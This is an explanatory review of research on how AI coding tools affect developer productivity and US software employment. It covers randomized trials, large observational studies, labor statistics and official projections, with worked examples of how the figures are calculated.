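One large project can also dominate the count. If a company merged the Bun port in a month when its engineers wrote 100,000 lines by hand, AI's share for that month would be 1,000,000 out of 1,100,000 lines, or 91%. Most of the AI's lines would translate decisions people had made over the previous five years.

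AI's share of code can also rise without people writing less. A team that writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and adds 9,000 from an agent reaches 90% with its own output unchanged. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports, citing the filing, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If people had written 10% of that, each engineer would have written 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe. If they wrote only as much as before, Claude's share would be about 98%. So either the true share is well above 90%, or the remainder includes code from other automatic tools.

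Agents can produce long programs as easily as short ones, so a 45-fold increase in code does not mean a 45-fold increase in useful software. Controlled trials have tried to answer the separate question of whether the tools made developers more productive.

These percentages are not shares of jobs, because coding is only part of an engineer's work, and having a machine write all the code adds the work of directing and checking it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run several agents at once while people choose priorities, judge results and decide what to release. Anthropic estimated, from ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. A month later, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code.

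## Whether the tools made developers more productive

Researchers test whether AI tools help developers get more done by comparing developers who have the tools with similar developers who don't, or by comparing the same developers' work with and without them.

### Autocomplete, 2022 and 2023

The most quoted result comes from an experiment run in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Everyone had to write the same simple web server, which reads a request and returns the right file or an error. They finished when their program passed twelve tests, and faster programmers earned more. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took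 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. The task also suited the tool, since nobody had to understand existing code or find out what a customer wanted. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, employed three of the four researchers. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of the research, found this to be the most repeated productivity figure in the work it covered. Taken at face value, the figure means coding became 2.26 times as fast. If coding takes 30% of an engineer's job, that would raise total output by only about 20%.

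Three companies then tested Copilot on their own developers' ordinary work: Microsoft from September 2022, and Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer in 2023. Each company chose at random who would get access first. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the data on 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025). They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the main program. Using Copilot raised the weekly number by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

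The interval is wide because output varied a lot from week to week and many people ignored the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Of the three results, only Microsoft's was clearly above zero by itself. A second experiment at Accenture was left incomplete when the company laid off 42% of the participants, and including its data lowers the combined estimate to 21%. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the changes, but at Accenture the rate at which code compiled successfully fell by 17%.

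According to MIT's Sloan business school, recent hires and junior developers increased their output by 27% to 39%, while senior developers increased theirs by 8% to 13%. All these figures are for autocomplete tools, so they are a poor guide to how today's agents affect productivity.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), tested later tools on much harder work. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, 246 in all, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make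 AI look better by splitting the work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine-learning experts 38%.

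Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew better. Someone who has maintained a program for five years may already know which line to change, and may know unwritten rules that the AI has no access to.

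Some readers blamed the slowdown on lack of practice. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI, and quotes Willison's view that the trial mainly showed a learning curve. But one person is weak evidence, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before, with no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours.

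The gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate their own gains. Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% productivity boost in late 2025, according to O'Reilly. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries. The practitioners also reported large benefits, but most of their organisations had no objective measure of productivity. Developers sometimes underestimate their gains too. The freelancers who built the web server put Copilot's benefit at 35%, below the measured 56%.

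In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) called these results an unreliable guide to the tools' effect because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

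One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, or about 25%. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it warned that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. Agents had also made time harder to measure, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. The 19% slowdown is still a sound result for those developers using the tools of early 2025, but it doesn't apply to current tools.

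### Agents in whole projects

Other researchers have studied existing projects and companies after developers adopted agents. These studies are much larger than METR's trials, but the researchers did not randomly assign who adopted agents.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and the complexity of the code by 41%, and both stayed high. Another analysis suggested that the messier code slowed later work. At least half of these projects had no more than three contributors, so their code may have had less review than a company would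 require.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found a more lasting gain in organisations. After Cursor made its agent the default, 24 organisations that used Cursor merged 39% more changes a week, compared with eight that didn't, according to the newsletter RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* The trade site LeadDev reports that teams did not have to undo or fix a larger share of the changes. But with only eight organisations for comparison, unusual events at one or two of them could noticeably change the result.

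*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study, found that the tools increased coding activity much more than software releases. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%.

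For agents that work alongside a developer, the gain was 741% in lines of code, 109% in commits, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate all these numbers. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. The timing of adoption could therefore account for some of the 109% gain in commits, but not most of it.

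The averages also count an occasional coder as much as a full-time engineer. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like professional engineers.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further human work, such as review. How well one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which would be 0 if they could not replace each other at all. The researchers estimate it at 0.25. If AI made the earlier stage's output unlimited while people did no more work at the next stage, output there would rise by the factor

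(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. With θ = 0.7, the factor is 0.3^(−1/3), or 1.49, so an unlimited supply of code would produce only 49% more finished work. This limit disappears if agents can do the later stage without people.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Tools | Change with AI | 95% interval |
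|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–2023 | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, returning developers | Agents, from August 2025 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new recruits | Agents, from August 2025 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
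| Demirer and colleagues | Agents working alongside a developer, 2025–2026 | 20% more releases | 15% to 25% more |

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. A developer who takes 56% less time on a task produces 126% more per hour, while one who takes 19% longer produces 16% less. Pull requests and releases also vary in size, so a developer can make more of them without doing more work.

The tasks differed even more. A toy web server starts from an empty file, whereas METR's first participants had to fit each change into a huge program they already knew well. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, a study published in October 2026, shows that existing projects still caused difficulties with tools newer than those of early 2025. Engineers at a robotics company completed no more tasks with an agent than without one, and were no faster. The agent did worst on the tasks most like those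 a language model had handled well in the researchers' earlier tests, because the engineers now had to combine many small changes within a real project. The engineers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in code quality narrowed from the first day of the trial to the second.

Developers may gain most on work they don't normally do. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a survey from November 2026, respondents said they often used agents for unfamiliar code and technologies, or for tasks they would otherwise have put off. Trials that time developers on their usual work will miss much of this benefit.

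Among early adopters of the agent Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Copilot's first users, whose model stayed the same throughout the study period, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models, rather than practice, explain most of that rise. None of the trials in the table tested the models of late 2026, which can handle far longer tasks.

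Finally, some studies measure productivity before the work is finished. He and colleagues cite research in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written by Claude Code, but that rate doesn't account for the time they spent checking. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a 2026 experiment with people building websites, participants with agents did better on the first task than those with chatbots, but they understood their code much less well and were no better at extending it. In the November survey, 49% of the answers about what took up time mentioned wrong or low-quality output, and 18% mentioned checking it. Its figure for hours saved excluded time that people spent on AI-generated material from colleagues.

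### When review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose ten engineers work a total of 300 hours a week. An agent halves the time they spend coding each feature, but review takes a third longer because nobody on the team wrote the code.

| Hours per feature | Before | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12 | 6 |
| Review | 6 | 8 |
| Design, meetings and other work | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 26 |

With 300 hours of work a week, the team used to finish 10 features at 30 hours each. It now finishes 11.5 at 26 hours each, a gain of 15%. If mistakes in the new code add two hours of later repairs per feature, each feature takes 28 hours and the gain falls to 7%.

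Even this assumes that anyone on the team can review code. Finishing 11.5 features takes 92 hours of review a week, up from 60. If two senior engineers do all the reviewing and can spare only 60 hours between them, at 8 hours per feature they can approve only 7.5 features. The team then delivers 25% less than before, while finished code waits for review. The team could train more reviewers or have agents check one another's work, as Sumner did with Bun. Someone who timed only the coding would conclude in every case that the agent had made the team twice as fast.

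### What the trials leave open about jobs

These trials measured the output of employed developers. If Microsoft had responded to Copilot by hiring fewer developers, comparing developers who had Copilot with those who didn't would not have revealed it, because the change would have affected the whole company. Most of the trials were also too short for firms to reorganise their teams.

A gain in productivity also doesn't show whether employment will rise or fall. If the 26% from the company experiments applied to an engineer's whole job, the earlier formula gives 11% fewer jobs at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and 12% more at 1.5. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of them, but no rise in total use of new apps in any. This suggests that demand may not absorb the extra software, but their data measure ratings and downloads rather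 than spending, and exclude the software that companies build for their own use.

The larger gains for junior developers are just as ambiguous. They could make a beginner more worth hiring, or allow a firm to get the same work done with fewer beginners. Employers might also leave posts empty because they wrongly believe, as METR's first participants did, that the tools have sped up work. To find out what employers did, researchers need hiring records, such as those of firms that adopted Copilot and firms that didn't.

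## Software jobs in total since ChatGPT

### Counts and pay up to 2025

The United States had about 123,000 more software developers in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Over the same period, employment fell by about a third among computer programmers, a much smaller occupation whose work is closer to pure coding.

| Occupation | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,595,000 | 1,694,000 | 1,718,000 |
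| Computer programmers | 147,000 | 121,000 | about 98,000 |
| Both together | 1,742,000 | 1,815,000 | about 1,816,000 |

The developer figure for 2025 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The programmer figure combines 92,230 payroll jobs listed by Wagedex, a site that republishes the bureau's data, with about 6,000 self-employed programmers, in line with their share in 2024.

Combined employment grew by about 2.5% a year between 2012 and 2022 and by about 1.4% a year after that. Most of the later growth came early, with developers gaining 97,000 jobs in 2023 alone. Between 2024 and 2025, developers gained about 24,000 jobs and programmers lost about 23,000, so changes of job title could account for all of the developers' gain. The bureau's survey of employers pools three years of answers, so these counts are slow to show sudden changes.

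Pay for software workers has kept rising, but more slowly than pay overall. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers. Over the preceding 12 months, median pay rose 2.0% for developers and testers together, 1.7% for programmers and 3.0% for all workers.

Lemire (2026) pointed out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher. This is good evidence against a collapse, but the comparison with 2021 hides the slowdown because much of the growth came before 2024.

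### The programming jobs that vanished in the headlines

The number of US computer programmers fell by 27.5% in two years, while the number of software developers, a separate occupation, fell by only 0.3%. In March 2025 news reports described the first figure as the loss of more than a quarter of US programming jobs. A commenter on Slashdot pointed out that there are few computer programmers. They held about 8% of the two occupations' combined jobs in 2022, so their losses lowered the total by a little over 2%.

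Programmer employment had also fallen this much before. The number of full-time programmers dropped 29% after the dot-com crash, from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The occupation never returned to its old size, but software work as a whole grew for the next two decades.

### Crane and Soto's missing coders

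Developer employment can reach a record high and still be lower than it would have been without AI. Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto tried to estimate the difference.

Crane and Soto started from a Labor Department rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, of how important programming skill is in each occupation. They counted everyone in an occupation rated above roughly 2.76 as a coder. Programmers score 4.75, network administrators 3.62 and database administrators 3.47. The department has no rating for software developers, so Crane and Soto gave them a 4. The ten occupations that qualified covered 3.7% of US employment, or about 5.8 million people. Developers and programmers make up only 45% of that group, which also includes web developers, statistical assistants and physicists.

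The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. But much else also changed in 2022, so Crane and Soto compared coders with their colleagues in other jobs. A software company that loses customers needs fewer engineers, salespeople and accountants. A tool that writes code should mainly reduce the need for engineers.

For each month, they worked out how fast coder employment would have grown if it had merely kept pace with the industries where coders work:

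z = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s₁ is the share of all coders who worked in industry 1 the month before, g₁ is the growth in that industry's employment excluding coders, and so on through all n industries. Suppose 60% of coders worked for software firms and 40% for banks. If software firms employ 5% more people in other jobs and banks 1% more, then z = 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. If the number of coders rises by only 0.4%, its growth is 3 percentage points below z. Crane and Soto attribute a gap like this to something that affected coders specifically.

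Before ChatGPT, coders' job growth already trailed that of their colleagues by about 1 percentage point a year, and afterwards the gap widened by 3.2 points. Coders' own growth slowed by 3.9 points, so conditions they shared with colleagues explain only about 0.7 points, or a sixth, of the slowdown. Shared conditions explain much more in industries where over a tenth of the workers are coders, accounting for 2.7 points of a 6.2-point slowdown.

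The estimate of 500,000 missing jobs comes from a shortfall of 3% a year for three years, which reduces 5.8 million jobs to 5.8 × 0.97³ = 5.3 million. Coder employment still grew, so most of the missing jobs are ones that employers never created. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI removed 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many people who would have become coders found other work, some of it perhaps in management jobs that now involve coding with AI. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI creates elsewhere by making the economy more productive. If the shortfall were spread evenly over the ten occupations, developers and programmers would account for about 225,000 of the missing jobs.

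The method gives sensible answers for the past. From 1980 the number of US bank tellers hardly changed, even though cash machines took over much of their work. Total bank employment grew strongly, and the formula correctly shows tellers falling far behind it. Crane and Soto also applied the method to the fifth of workers least exposed to AI. Most versions showed no clear change after 2022, but one that left out 2022 and 2023 showed a slowdown of about 1 point a year.

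The result depends partly on how broadly coders are defined. When Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates remained negative, but about half lost statistical significance. Leaving out software developers made little difference, so the slowdown isn't limited to them.

The timing is also ambiguous. On a chart, the gap between coders and their colleagues widens noticeably only in mid-2024, which fits a gradual response to improving tools. But a formal test places a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect the test mixed up the end of the pandemic with the arrival of AI.

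Even if AI caused the loss of jobs, that doesn't prove that AI has made coders more productive. An employer who expects to need fewer engineers in two years may stop hiring now to avoid the cost of dismissing people later. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages, though a shift towards older, better-paid staff could have hidden one.

### Over-hiring, interest rates, taxes and offshoring

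Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more of their time and money online. Employment in the software industry grew by 8.8% a year before the pandemic and by 10.4% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then almost stopped growing. By 2025, employment in coder-intensive industries was about where it would have been if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate. Over-hiring during the pandemic therefore explains the later weakness of these industries quite well.

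Overhiring doesn't easily explain why coders fell behind their colleagues. Companies would have had to hire too many coders in particular, but according to Crane and Soto, coder employment had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022, so there was no obvious surplus.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which hurt companies that depended on cheap money to expand. Most of the damage should have affected engineers and other staff alike, and Crane and Soto's formula removes that shared effect. Some damage specific to engineers could remain if companies cut long-term projects first, since those mostly employ engineers. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Tucker that attributes up to a quarter of a recent fall in young people's employment to monetary policy. It also cites a check that found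 AI-exposed occupations no more sensitive to interest rates than others, although the check used only an indirect measure.

The tax explanation is harder to dismiss, because it applies to developers' salaries specifically. Until 2022, US companies could deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. From that year, a law passed in 2017 required them to spread the deduction over several years. Under the old rule, a company with $1 million in revenue that spends all of it on developers' pay has no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the pay each year, it has a taxable profit of $800,000 in the first year and owes $168,000 at the 21% corporate rate, with no cash left to pay it. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

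Crane and Soto cite two studies of the tax change that reached different conclusions. One found that companies cut research spending, while the other, which covered more companies over a longer period, found no cut in their in-house research. The pattern across industries counts against the tax as the main cause. The tax should have mattered most in the software industry, but coders fell behind their colleagues by an extra 3.0 points a year even in industries that employ relatively few of them, almost the same as in the economy as a whole.

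Offshoring could produce the pattern that Crane and Soto found, since a bank that moves its programming to India keeps its tellers at home. In one of their historical examples, data entry workers fell behind their colleagues from the 1990s on, and the formula can't separate the two suggested causes, the internet and the transfer of jobs abroad.

About 40% of coders work for firms that design systems and write software under contract, work that clients can easily send overseas. The result barely changed when Crane and Soto left those firms out. Companies had also been sending programming work abroad for decades while coder employment grew by nearly 5% a year, so offshoring explains the slowdown only if offshoring sped up at about the same time. Vault, a careers site, still lists outsourcing alongside AI among the reasons for programmers' decline.

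AI is a plausible cause of much of the gap between coders and their colleagues, but a much weaker explanation for the technology industry's overall slump. None of this evidence quantifies AI's share.

### The recovery in job postings

US job postings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, according to Crane and Soto, and then stayed mostly flat. In October 2026 Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a rise of 15%. A Chinese news brief, DoNews' *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026), cites data from the research arm of the job site Indeed showing that software postings had risen by nearly 15% since February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, while hiring overall had fallen by 7%.

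The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole slump. Postings collapsed when the tools could do little more than complete a programmer's lines, and recovered while agents were becoming able to carry out whole tasks. The restored tax deduction may have helped the recovery after mid-2025, and some employers were hiring people to build AI products.

The recovery is also partial. If postings fell from 100 to 50 and then rose by 15%, they were at about 58 in 2026, still more than 40% below the unusually high level of 2022.

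Senior positions accounted for 71% of the growth in postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and AI-related positions for 37%, with some jobs in both groups. Total postings can therefore recover while beginners continue to struggle, and employment among the youngest developers has fallen. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because a company may advertise a job for months without filling it, or fill several jobs from one advertisement.

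### Studies that found no clear effect

Crane and Soto looked at one group of workers. Other economists have compared employment in all the occupations most exposed to AI with employment in the less exposed ones, and most have found no clear difference. They include researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and at Anthropic.

Both sets of results can be right. Crane and Soto found that the most exposed occupations hold about 19% of US private-sector jobs and include nearly all coders, who make up roughly a fifth of the group. If coder employment were 9% lower than it would otherwise have been and no other occupation in the group had lost jobs, employment in the whole group would be less than 2% lower. Ordinary fluctuations in a household survey could easily hide a difference that small.

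In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had made little difference to wages or employment. Young Danes in occupations exposed to AI did lose ground, but Meng and Chen report that the losses were not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use, where one would expect them if AI were the cause.

Findings like these are often cited as proof that AI isn't eliminating jobs. Meng and Chen asked how large a loss the US data could have missed. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their time. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%.

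If 100 people each work 40 hours a week and use AI for 5% of that time, they use it for 200 of their 4,000 hours. In Meng and Chen's data, each hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours, so these workers would save about 72 hours a week, the equivalent of 1.8 full-time jobs. The benchmark is the loss of those 1.8 jobs, which would happen if employers cut staff by the full amount of time saved.

Meng and Chen then recalculated the Budget Lab's comparison and found that the largest loss consistent with its margin of error was 0.39 hours of employment per hour of AI use. For the same 100 workers, that is 78 hours, or 1.95 jobs. This is more than the 1.8 jobs' worth of time saved, so every hour saved could have become an hour of lost employment. A second comparison, modelled on the work of the economist Bharat Chandar, gave an upper limit of 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35.

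The data are equally consistent with no loss at all, so this is not evidence that the jobs disappeared. The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is also small. Meng and Chen assumed that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. If use rose just over 10% more steeply than that, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out the possibility that all the saved time turned into lost jobs. They acknowledge making some of their choices after seeing the results.

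Unemployment figures are also inconclusive. Meng and Chen estimate that the unemployment rate in exposed occupations rose by 0.2 percentage points relative to other occupations, with an interval from a 0.15-point fall to a 0.58-point rise. That figure wouldn't include people who gave up looking for work or took a job in another occupation.

### Lower official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects developer jobs to grow for another decade, but by much less than it did two years ago.

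| Period | Developers | Programmers | Developer jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% | 1,996,000 |
| 2024–34 | +15.8% | −6% | 1,962,000 |
| 2025–35 | +10% | −7.3% | 1,893,000 |

The newest figure for programmers comes from Wagedex. Projected growth for developers and testers combined fell from 17% to 10%. The bureau now expects about 100,000 fewer developers in 2035 than it previously expected for 2033.

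The Bureau of Labor Statistics' reasons for expecting growth have hardly changed. More products contain software, companies want to build AI systems and robots, and threats to computer security create work. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) relied on the argument from demand to explain the first of these projections in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*. They accepted that productivity gains could outweigh the extra demand but saw "no clear evidence" that this would happen. The Bureau attributes the decline it expects for programmers to automation and the shift of their tasks to other computer occupations.

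The bureau's method extends past relationships into the future, so weaker recent growth in developer jobs probably explains part of the cut. The bureau adjusts for a new technology only when the evidence is convincing. Machovec and colleagues defend this caution by citing truck drivers. The bureau ignored predictions in the 2010s that self-driving vehicles would replace these drivers, and the number of drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

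In their other, less reassuring example, the bureau did adjust its forecast for people who process photographs as digital cameras replaced film. It projected that their jobs would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014, but they fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800.

In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the economy will have full employment in 2035. The bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past. AI agents' time horizons are now doubling every few months, so the projection of 10% growth is best read as what would happen if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

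In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began to publish a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines three measures of what AI could do with two measures of what people use it for, and sorts 831 occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". The three measures of what AI could do are based on its abilities in mid-2023 or earlier, before coding agents worked well.

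The bureau expects the 206 occupations in the top group to fare very differently. TechInformed reports that the group includes web developers, whose jobs the bureau expects to grow by nearly 4% by 2035, and customer service representatives, whose jobs it expects to fall by 5%. The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) adds that over 100 of the 206 have median pay of at least $75,000 and should grow over the decade.

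## Why the loss has fallen on junior developers

US payroll records show that employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, but has held up much better among their older colleagues. A study of firms that bought GitHub Copilot links part of the fall in hiring to the tool.

### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs the payrolls of US companies employing more than 26 million people. The study follows a fixed set of these companies from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using earlier estimates of how many of their tasks a language model could take on. Software developers and computer programmers are in the most exposed group, along with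 accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

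About half of the 19% comes from growth in less exposed work, so it is not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared. The figure also covers work outside software, and leaving out every computer occupation hardly changes the results. For developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October 2026, reports large declines since November 2022 among those aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers. The first version of the study, from August 2025, put employment of the youngest developers nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak.

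After 2022, a gap in hiring opened between young people in exposed occupations and those in the least exposed ones. The separation rate, which counts both dismissals and resignations, fell for both groups over the same period, at least as much in the exposed occupations.

The job losses barely affected pay. For a while, young developers' base pay even grew somewhat faster than older developers', which is odd if employers wanted fewer young developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

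The payroll study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. The study used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the AI, for example to learn something or check their own work. Young people's employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation by which an occupation leaned towards handing over tasks. The relationship weakened steadily with age and had almost vanished among workers in their forties. Higher interest rates or a general slump would not obviously produce that pattern.

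### How well the gap holds up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive facts and do not estimate how much of the change AI caused, but they do test several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect other than exposure to AI. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at companies with records since 2018.

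| Other differences between occupations taken into account | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Adjusting for interest rates doesn't change the gap, and adjusting for remote work changes it little. Adjusting for education halves it, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The table is consistent with two explanations. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

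Researchers still dispute whether remote work explains the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work could account for the falling share of juniors among new hires in jobs exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied the method as closely as they could with ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted the fall. Brynjolfsson's team identified juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used a seniority rating for each role, so the two teams may have been counting different people.

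Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative level peaked in mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by about November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came afterwards and took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. A rebound from the pandemic would explain the first part of the fall, but not why it continued for three more years.

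AI is unlikely to have caused all of the decline in junior developers' employment since November 2022, because chatbots at that time could do only small pieces of a job. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably drove the earlier losses.

The pattern is also weaker outside ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure could easily be zero. ADP's sample contains few very small firms and, by design, no new ones, so it would miss young people who joined start-ups instead. But almost all the difference between the two sources is in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where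 many developers work, the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The evidence is therefore stronger for these industries than for the economy as a whole.

A further weakness appeared when the researchers revised their data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, which were the main results of earlier versions, still point the same way but now depend more on how the calculation is set up. The adjustment matters because a firm in trouble may stop hiring everyone. If young people in jobs exposed to AI happen to work at such firms, the fall in their employment could be wrongly attributed to AI.

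### A natural experiment in contract dates

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used US résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted an AI tool with firms that didn't. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), they found that junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment hardly changed. They called this "seniority-biased" technological change. Adopting firms also increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs, which is a more specific sign of AI's effect than a fall in junior employment.

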